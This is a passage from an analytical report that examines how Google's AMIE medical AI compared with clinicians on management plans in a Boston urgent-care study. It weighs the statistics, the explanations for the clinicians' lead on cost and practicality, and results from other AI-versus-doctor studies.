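The study did not establish a difference in appropriateness (p = 0.1), but the data lean towards the clinicians. Seventeen of AMIE's plans scored below 4, compared with six of the clinicians'. Without the correction for testing five questions, the p-value would be about 0.02. The result deserves attention despite its corrected p-value, partly because appropriateness probably matters more to a patient than cost does.

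Only the safety scores are nearly identical. This is a little surprising, because AMIE's lack of access to health records should affect safety too. For example, AMIE could not check a patient's kidney function before suggesting a painkiller. Such problems may have been rare among these patients. It is also unclear from the preprint whether the evaluators could see the records. If they couldn't, they would have missed the same dangers that AMIE did.

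### How an even split can hide a lead

The side-by-side question was simply which plan was of better quality:

| Median judgement | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician's plan much better | 5 |
| Clinician's plan slightly better | 21 |
| Equal quality | 47 |
| AMIE's plan slightly better | 20 |
| AMIE's plan much better | 5 |

The evaluators saw a difference between the plans for 51 patients, compared with 31 for the diagnoses. So when Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe the two sides as "on par", this holds for the totals but not for individual patients, about half of whom would have had a better plan from one side than from the other. (Even for the totals, the 95% interval runs from a 13-point lead for AMIE to a 15-point lead for the clinicians.)

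AMIE's plans were rated about level with the clinicians' overall, despite leading on none of the four qualities, partly because practicality and cost effectiveness did not separate the plans for most patients. Both plans got a 5 for practicality in at least 66 cases and a 5 for cost effectiveness in at least 54. The clinicians' significant leads on these two qualities come from a minority of patients, so AMIE's plan could still be rated higher for other reasons in many of the remaining cases.

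Evaluators must have valued something besides practicality. Only seven of the clinicians' plans scored below 5 for it, so for at least 18 of the 25 patients for whom evaluators preferred AMIE's plan, the clinician's plan had a perfect practicality score. AMIE's plan may have been more appropriate for some of these patients, since 24 of the clinicians' plans scored below 5 for appropriateness. Or evaluators may have liked something the form didn't ask about separately, such as thoroughness or clear advice on when to seek help.

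The strong preferences split five to five, so they do not support another possible explanation, that AMIE won narrowly and lost badly. That pattern would lower its average scores without changing the number of wins.

The evaluators had no instructions on how to weigh the four qualities against each other, so the 26 to 25 split depends on what these eight internists value. A clinic on a tight budget might well prefer more of the clinicians' plans. Yesil concluded from the *Lancet* version that "human doctors still write better treatment plans". That conclusion is defensible based on the separate scores, but the evaluators' overall preference in the preprint doesn't support it.

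### The plans with low scores

Averages give little information about the lowest-rated plans, which should concern a clinic most. Four of AMIE's plans scored 2 for appropriateness, as did four for cost effectiveness, two for practicality and two for safety. None of the clinicians' plans scored below 3 on any of these measures.

A single harsh evaluator can't explain these low scores. They are medians, so at least two of the three evaluators gave each of these plans a 2 or lower. The preprint does not describe the plans, though a paragraph on each would take up only half a page. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two with low safety scores recommended a dangerous drug, delayed an urgent test or did something else, and these failures would need different fixes. The rewriting may also have damaged some of the plans, as it did a few of the AMIE texts that the team checked.

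The twelve low scores could belong to as few as four plans or as many as twelve. If there were four bad plans, all of them would come from the same side by chance about one time in eight. With six or more, the probability would be about 3% or less, and the low scores would look like a sign of a real weakness in AMIE's plans.

The median can also hide a danger. Suppose one evaluator notices that a painkiller in the plan is risky with the patient's blood thinner and scores the plan 1 for safety, while the other two miss this and score it 5. The published score would then be 5. For safety, the lowest of the three scores would be more useful than the median, and the team could publish it without collecting new data.

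### What 98 cases can show about rare harm

Two of AMIE's 98 plans received a safety score of 2, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 7%. If one in ten of its plans were this worrying, the evaluators would very probably have given more low scores, so the study gives some reassurance that harmful plans are not common.

No plan scored 1 for safety, but the sample is too small to rule out rare dangerous plans. When something happens in none of *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, which is about 3% here. This limit applies to the clinicians' 98 plans as well as to AMIE's.

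If one in 200 of AMIE's plans would seriously injure a patient, a study of 98 patients would include no such plan about 61% of the time. At that rate, about seven of the 1,452 urgent care visits the Boston clinic scheduled during the study period would have involved a dangerous plan. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 plans, researchers would need about 3,000 cases and evaluators who recognise the mistake.

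The patients in Boston were at lower risk than many others because the study excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues write that AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans were similarly safe. The study was far too small to show whether this is true for serious but uncommon mistakes.

### Google's explanation for the clinicians' lead

Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE scored lower for cost and practicality partly because it lacked context, so it left more diagnoses open and called for more tests.

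For example, suppose a 58-year-old woman tells AMIE that her lower back has hurt for three weeks and that her left leg sometimes tingles. She adds that a surgeon removed a lump from her breast years ago, but she isn't sure what the lump was.

| | AMIE | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | None | Normal strength and reflexes; a laboratory report in the record showing that the lump was harmless |
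| Diagnoses still open | Muscle strain, trapped nerve, cancer that has spread to the spine | Muscle strain, mildly irritated nerve |
| Tests | Blood tests and an MRI scan | None for now |
| Treatment | Painkiller and physiotherapy | Painkiller and staying active |
| Follow-up | Discuss the scan within two weeks | Return in four weeks if no better, or at once if the leg becomes weak |

The scan AMIE recommended is a reasonable precaution if the lump might have been cancer, but mostly a waste of money once the clinician has read the laboratory report. An evaluator who knew about the report would give AMIE's plan a low score for cost effectiveness, though perhaps not for safety. Without that information, an evaluator might even think the clinician had been careless.

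Back pain is a good example because doctors generally avoid ordering early scans for it unless there are warning signs, and a chatbot has to rely on the patient to report most of those signs. Patients with back pain were also overrepresented in the study, so if AMIE ordered too many tests for them in particular, its cost scores would be somewhat better with the clinic's usual mix of patients.

The explanation is plausible, and Brodeur and colleagues could test it with the data they have. If AMIE orders more tests because it keeps more diagnoses open, its cost scores should be lowest for the patients with the longest original lists. The clinicians' lead should also be smaller for telehealth visits, where they could examine less, and it should come from the diagnostic steps more than from treatment or follow-up. (The evaluators scored each plan as a whole, so checking this last point would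 require new ratings.)

The researchers also write that AMIE "requires further alignment to aspects of cost-effectiveness and practicality", meaning that its behaviour needs adjusting to the costs and constraints of the place where it works. This is slightly at odds with the idea that missing information caused the gap, because if that were the only cause, AMIE would need more information but no adjustment, though the researchers may well think it needs both.

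### Other explanations

AMIE may order too many tests and referrals regardless of how much information it has. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a comparison across 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. This could reflect a general tendency to over-order, but it could also occur if the models had less information than the doctors, so the ratio alone does not settle the question for AMIE.

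The clinicians also knew their own health system. A doctor at the clinic knows which physiotherapist has appointments this month and how long an MRI scan takes to arrange, and the practicality question was about "our health system". Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam mention the clinicians' experience of their workplace as part of the explanation. This experience seems to explain the lead in practicality better than the lack of a physical examination does, because examining a patient doesn't reveal waiting times. Most of the evaluators worked at the same hospital, so they may also have found its usual approach more practical than an equally good alternative.

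Timing probably mattered too. AMIE wrote its plan before the visit, while the clinicians' plans come from notes written at or after it. By then the patient may have refused physiotherapy because of work, and the clinician may have replaced it with exercises at home. Plans adjusted after talking with the patient should be easier to carry out, whoever wrote them. The cost scale also refers to "this point in the patient's care", and the two plans were written at different points. Suggesting a blood test can be a sensible way to prepare for an examination but may look pointless afterwards.

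The template that Gemini used to rewrite the plans is a less likely explanation for the gap in cost, because padding short plans and condensing long ones should have narrowed it. However, cutting AMIE's lists of diagnoses could have widened the gap, for example by removing the possible cancer that justified the MRI scan.

In Google's simulated visits, Liévin and colleagues found no aspect of management on which the physicians did better than AMIE. Those physicians had neither an examination nor a real patient's record. This fits the idea that the Boston clinicians did better because they knew more about their patients. But the physicians in the simulation also worked by text chat outside their own clinics, and the simulation used a different version of AMIE, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations either.

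A rerun on the 98 saved chats could. The team would have AMIE write four plans for each patient:

1. from the chat alone;
2. from the chat, the health record and the examination findings;
3. from the chat and a page about local services, prices and waiting times;
4. from all of these together.

Someone would have to copy the examination findings out of the clinicians' notes without the clinicians' conclusions, which is tedious but feasible for 98 patients. Evaluators would then score the plans without knowing which was which. If adding the record and the examination findings closed the gap, Brodeur and colleagues would be right. If adding the page about local services closed it, a clinic could fix much of the problem in an afternoon. If AMIE still ordered too much with all of this information, the fault would lie in the model.

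### Ratings in place of outcomes

No patient in Boston was treated according to AMIE's plan; the patients received whatever care their clinicians chose. Tundra Space's *A Prospective Cohort Study of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer's Ability* reproduces the registration, which lists the study as observational. The patients' recoveries could therefore help evaluate the clinicians' plans but not AMIE's.

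The safety scores are physicians' predictions of what would happen if a patient followed the plan. Doctors are reasonably good at spotting a wrong dose or a missing warning, but less able to foresee the effects of an unnecessary scan, such as three more appointments about a harmless spot on a kidney. The raters also assume that patients do what the plan recommends, so a six-step plan may be worse than it looks if most patients stop after two steps.

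Cost would be the easiest thing to measure properly. Researchers could use a public fee schedule to price every test, drug and referral in AMIE's original plans and the clinicians' actual orders. They would have to decide how to count conditional advice such as "get an MRI scan if the pain persists". They should also publish the median alongside the average, because a few expensive scans could skew the average. The result would be a cost per patient, which a clinic can use, whereas a difference of 0.4 points on a five-point scale could mean ten dollars or a thousand.

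The Boston study had no control group, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge, so it could not show whether AMIE changes how many tests patients actually have. If 40% of visits normally lead to a test, a controlled study would need about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% when clinicians see AMIE's output. At the rate the Boston clinic produced analysable cases, that would take more than five years.

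Comparing health outcomes would require even more patients, because serious outcomes are rare in urgent care. Detecting a rise in missed serious illness from 1% to 2% of patients would require about 2,300 patients in each group, and follow-up long enough for the illness to come to light. The Chinese trial described in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* analysed 2,069 patients in total. That was enough to measure the length of consultations and how easy patients found it to communicate with the doctor (3.99 out of 5 with the chatbot, 3.44 without), but it would be too few to detect such a rise.

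Testing AMIE's plans directly would mean treating some patients according to them. A cautious first step would be for a physician to examine each patient, read AMIE's plan, and approve or change it before anyone acts on it, recording every change and the reason for it. A hundred such visits would be too few to measure rare harm, but they would show how often a doctor who has examined the patient considers AMIE's plan good enough to use.

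## How the result compares with other tests of AI against clinicians

AI did better against clinicians in most other tests than AMIE did in Boston, and the difference was largest for management plans. Clinicians in the other tests mostly had less information than those in Boston, and the tests scored different things.

### AMIE with patient actors

Google first compared AMIE with doctors in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Each actor played the same patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the physicians, but each consultation was a single chat of at most 20 minutes.

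The second study is the one by Liévin and colleagues on management, which first appeared as a preprint. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India on 100 scripted cases. Each case ran over three text chats a day or two apart, and the actor reported new symptoms and test results each time. After every visit, AMIE and the doctor filled in the same questionnaire, which included a management plan. Ten specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them. These are some of the preprint's results:

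| Plans with a favourable rating | AMIE | Doctors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall, visit 1 | 88% | 74% | 0.019 |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 1 | 94% | 67% | <0.001 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines, visit 1 | 89% | 75% | 0.007 |
| No inappropriate investigations, visit 2 | 79% | 83% | 0.716 |
| No inappropriate investigations, visit 3 | 83% | 86% | 0.862 |

The June 2026 *Nature* version has a wider gap in the first row. In Boston, by contrast, evaluators preferred AMIE's plans about as often as the clinicians', and the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost effective.

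### Why AMIE's lead did not carry over to real patients

In the simulation, AMIE and the doctors both had only what the actor typed and the test results the script supplied. If the patient with the cough had a normal chest X-ray last month, a Boston clinician could find the report and skip the test, but the simulated patients had no charts. Palepu and colleagues list the lack of chart review among their study's limitations.

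The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. They typed instead of talking, worked outside their own clinics, and had instructions to base their decisions on British guidelines where appropriate. They could search the same library of 627 guideline documents as AMIE, but AMIE could make far more use of it because a doctor cannot read 200 pages while a patient waits in a chat window. During the chat, a second part of the system selected about six documents, typically 30 to 50 pages each, drafted four plans and merged them, with a target of no more than a minute.

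The scoring rewarded following guidelines. Six of the 15 items used to rate the plans concerned guidelines, and each case came with a reference plan written to match them. For a separate set of ratings, the researchers adapted a published list of twelve features of good management, but they left out knowledge of how the health system works because it depends on the place. That knowledge is close to what the practicality question measured in the Boston study, where the clinicians did well. The item closest to Boston's cost question was whether a plan avoided inappropriate investigations, and AMIE did not lead on it at either follow-up visit.

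AMIE's plans were also much more precise, for example in naming a drug, its dose and how long to take it. This kind of detail earned little credit in the Boston study, because Gemini rewrote every plan as six steps of at most 20 words.

The simulation also used an older base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google had trained further on medical conversations, while the Boston version relied on prompts and a newer general-purpose model. These differences could have favored either version. Still, a lack of medical knowledge seems unlikely to explain AMIE's weaker results in Boston. Palepu and colleagues also tested AMIE and a few primary care physicians on 600 questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 58% of the harder questions correctly and the physicians 48%.

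The missing record and the choice of what to score probably matter most, but no study has varied these conditions one at a time. Google has since removed one of the limits. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a version that talks with patients by video and guides them through parts of a physical examination. The August 2026 study included 300 live consultations and 30 primary care physicians, but the patients were still actors, who can report findings they don't have, such as a tender abdomen.

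### Real patients in virtual urgent care

The closest parallel to the Boston study is a study at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that uses an AI system from K Health. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared the system's advice with the doctors' decisions in 461 visits (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025).

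K Health's system works differently from AMIE. It asks about 25 structured questions in five minutes and reads the patient's medical record. It combines rules based on guidelines with several smaller models trained on records from a telehealth clinic, rather than using a language model. The doctor then sees the patient by video and makes the final decisions.

Four experienced physicians judged the visits, with two on each case and a third when the first two disagreed strongly. They read the patient's answers and a transcript of the video visit, then rated each side's diagnosis and management together:

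| Rating | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other side | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The two sides got equal ratings in the remaining 67.9% of visits.

Unlike the Boston evaluators, these judges knew which advice came from the AI, and some of them were K Health employees. The AI did better in about 96 visits and the doctors in about 52, so the AI would have had no lead if about 22 of its wins, or 5% of all visits, had gone to the doctors instead. That much bias is plausible among judges who know which answer is their employer's.

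The selection of visits also favoured the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues included only types of complaint for which earlier work had found the system accurate, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. They also left out 133 visits in which the system had withheld its advice because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed emergency care. Counting those visits as failures would lower the AI's share of optimal ratings from 77% to about 60%. That would be harsh, since withholding advice when uncertain is safer than always answering, but the doctors had to treat those patients anyway.

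The study shares the Boston study's biggest problem, because the doctors could read the AI's advice before deciding. They had to scroll down to see it, and nobody recorded how often they did. The Boston surveys at least give a minimum number of clinicians who had read AMIE's output.

The K Health result fits Google's explanation for AMIE's lower scores on practicality and cost. K Health's system had the medical record, and the doctors could not physically examine patients, so they had less of an advantage than the doctors in Boston. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the doctors adapted better when new information came up during the visit, after the AI had given its advice. However, "optimal" in this study meant that the diagnosis was appropriate and the management followed guidelines. A plan could earn that rating without being the cheapest or most practical, so the study does not test whether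 the AI would also have matched the doctors on cost and practicality.

### Emergency patients' records

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with two internists on the records of emergency patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess. The model and the internists read the same notes, as available at three points, and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. The internists did not meet the patients or see the model's answers. Peter Brodeur is also the first author of the Boston AMIE study.

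Two other internists graded the lists on the Bond/Graber scale, with the same cut-off for a hit as in the AMIE study. The preprint reports these shares of hits for 79 patients:

| Notes available | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 80% | 76% | 68% |

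*Science* published the study of 76 patients in spring 2026. At triage, the model was right for 67.1% of patients and the two internists for 55.3% and 50.0%, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model was right for nine more patients than the better internist. If the two had assessed separate samples of patients, the 95% interval for this gap would run from about 4 points in the internist's favour to 27 in the model's. Comparing their answers patient by patient would probably narrow the interval.

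This design fixes two weaknesses of the Boston comparison. The doctors answered independently of the AI, and their accuracy was scored on the same scale, which indicates how hard the cases were. AMIE's first five entries included the final diagnosis for 85% of its patients, compared with 67% for o1 at triage. Experienced internists scored only 50% to 55% on the same triage notes, so the gap is probably due more to o1 having sicker patients and less information than to AMIE being the better AI.

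The blinding also worked better than in the Boston study. The graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, whereas the Boston evaluators made a guess in 84% of cases. Short lists of diseases reveal less about who wrote them than management plans do, and the AI and clinicians who produced these lists had worked from the same notes.

The comparison still has weaknesses. The two graders were co-authors of the study and had also settled the final diagnoses. Each list could hold up to five diagnoses, so an internist who stopped at two had fewer chances to include the right one. At admission, the model and the internists could also read the admitting doctors' own assessment in the notes, which may be one reason the model's lead over the better internist shrank to three patients.

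The emergency comparison also provides little evidence about care plans. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. The paper that reported the emergency comparison tested management only on five written cases. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 86% on these cases, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources in a previous study. Those scores came from prepared marking schemes, which tend to reward thorough answers.

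### Harm in management advice

The results of a study designed to find harmful advice are less reassuring than AMIE's safety ratings in Boston. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The main analysis in the current version, from mid-2026, covers 20 language models and four AI tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

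Unlike in the Boston study, the researchers compiled a list of 4,249 things a doctor might do across the cases, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug, before grading any answers. Three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. An automated grader, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, compared each answer with the list. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one. A failure counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

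Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. On the Boston form, evaluators judged whether a plan was likely to cause avoidable harm "if carried out", which directs attention to what the plan recommends. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's plans contain a severe error and 80% of those errors are omissions. An evaluator who notices only harmful recommendations would then object to 2% of the plans, the same share of AMIE's plans that got a safety score of 2 in Boston. Given the form's wording, it is risky to assume that the safety scores cover omissions as well as harmful recommendations. The Boston evaluators may well have lowered some safety scores for missing tests, though, or marked those plans down for appropriateness instead.

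Wu and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates of how often patients come to harm in practice, and the rates do not mean that up to a quarter of AMIE's plans were dangerous. Their cases were harder than most urgent care visits, because doctors send questions to specialists when a case puzzles them. The automated grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

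Their paper includes an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the base model for AMIE's first 50 Boston chats. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini suggested going ahead with the next infusion after giving her drugs to prevent another reaction. A different model gave a stronger answer, which was to cancel the infusion and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. This is a single case, and AMIE's own prompts might have led to different advice, but Gemini's answer reads like a careful plan, and an evaluator without the right specialist knowledge could easily have approved it.

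Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems. A similar control would help interpret the Boston safety scores. If evaluators gave a plan of "rest, and return if it gets worse" a 5 for safety nearly as often as they did the real plans, the scores would mainly reflect the patients' low risk.

The paper also includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who wrote plans for six cases each. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but they left out many good recommendations that the AI had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. This is relevant to the Boston clinicians who had read AMIE's output. They probably gained something from it, but they are unlikely to have simply copied it. (The physicians in the randomised study could ask for a full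 plan, whereas AMIE mainly gave the Boston clinicians a history and possible diagnoses.)

### Google's nationwide randomised study

Google's trial with Included Health should provide the control group that the Boston study lacked. Google Research announced the trial in February 2026, when it still needed approval from an ethics board. Google planned to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the use of its AI in virtual care with standard practice. In June, Schaekermann (2026) wrote in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* that Google had launched the trial. Neither post gives the number of patients, the main outcome or an end date.

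It is unclear whether the trial will compare the AI's diagnoses and plans with a clinician's. The February announcement mentions patient and clinician experience, safety and usefulness, but no such comparison. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) describes the aim as determining the effect of conversational AI on virtual care. The trial will therefore most likely compare visits that involve the AI with visits that don't. That would show whether adding the AI improves care, which matters more to a clinic than whose plan is rated higher, but not whether the AI's own plan was as good as the clinician's.

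The researchers could use the trial to answer both questions with little extra work. Clinicians in the control group would presumably write their diagnoses and plans without seeing the AI's. The researchers could give the AI transcripts of those visits, with the clinician's conclusions removed, and have outside physicians rate both sets of answers. The AI would not have asked its own questions, but it and the clinician would reach their answers independently. Since all the visits are virtual, the results would apply less to clinics where doctors can examine their patients.

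### Where the results agree and where they conflict

The table compares the designs. The last row refers to the randomised study by Wu and colleagues.

| Test | Same information for both sides? | Could the doctors see the AI's answer? | Did the judges know the source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | No, clinicians had more | Yes, in many visits | Often guessed it | Similar overall, clinicians ahead on cost and practicality |
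| AMIE with actors, several visits | Yes | No | No | AMIE level or ahead |
| Virtual urgent care | No, doctors also had the video visit | Yes, if they scrolled down | Yes | AI ahead |
| Emergency records | Yes | No | Rarely guessed it | AI ahead on diagnosis |
| Specialist questions | Yes | Only when assigned or free to use AI | Automated grading | Many AI systems ahead |

None of these studies found AI significantly worse than doctors at diagnosis. AI did best when it and the doctors worked from the same text, the situation least like an ordinary appointment. The Boston study's finding of no significant difference in diagnosis is therefore believable, although 98 patients were too few to rule out a difference.

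The agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from five separate teams, but Adam Rodman co-wrote every study in the table except the one on virtual urgent care. A separate group did that study, but K Health paid for it and its judges knew which answers were the AI's.

The results on management plans conflict less than they appear to. AMIE matched or beat doctors when actors played the patients, and K Health's system beat doctors with real patients, while the Boston clinicians did better than AMIE on cost and practicality. But none of the other studies in the table scored those two qualities separately, and Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore financial harm. The comparison that Cheng described did measure cost, and the language models did much worse on it than the physicians. The evidence so far suggests that AI can choose medically sound tests and treatments about as well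 as doctors can, but is worse at leaving out the ones a patient doesn't need.
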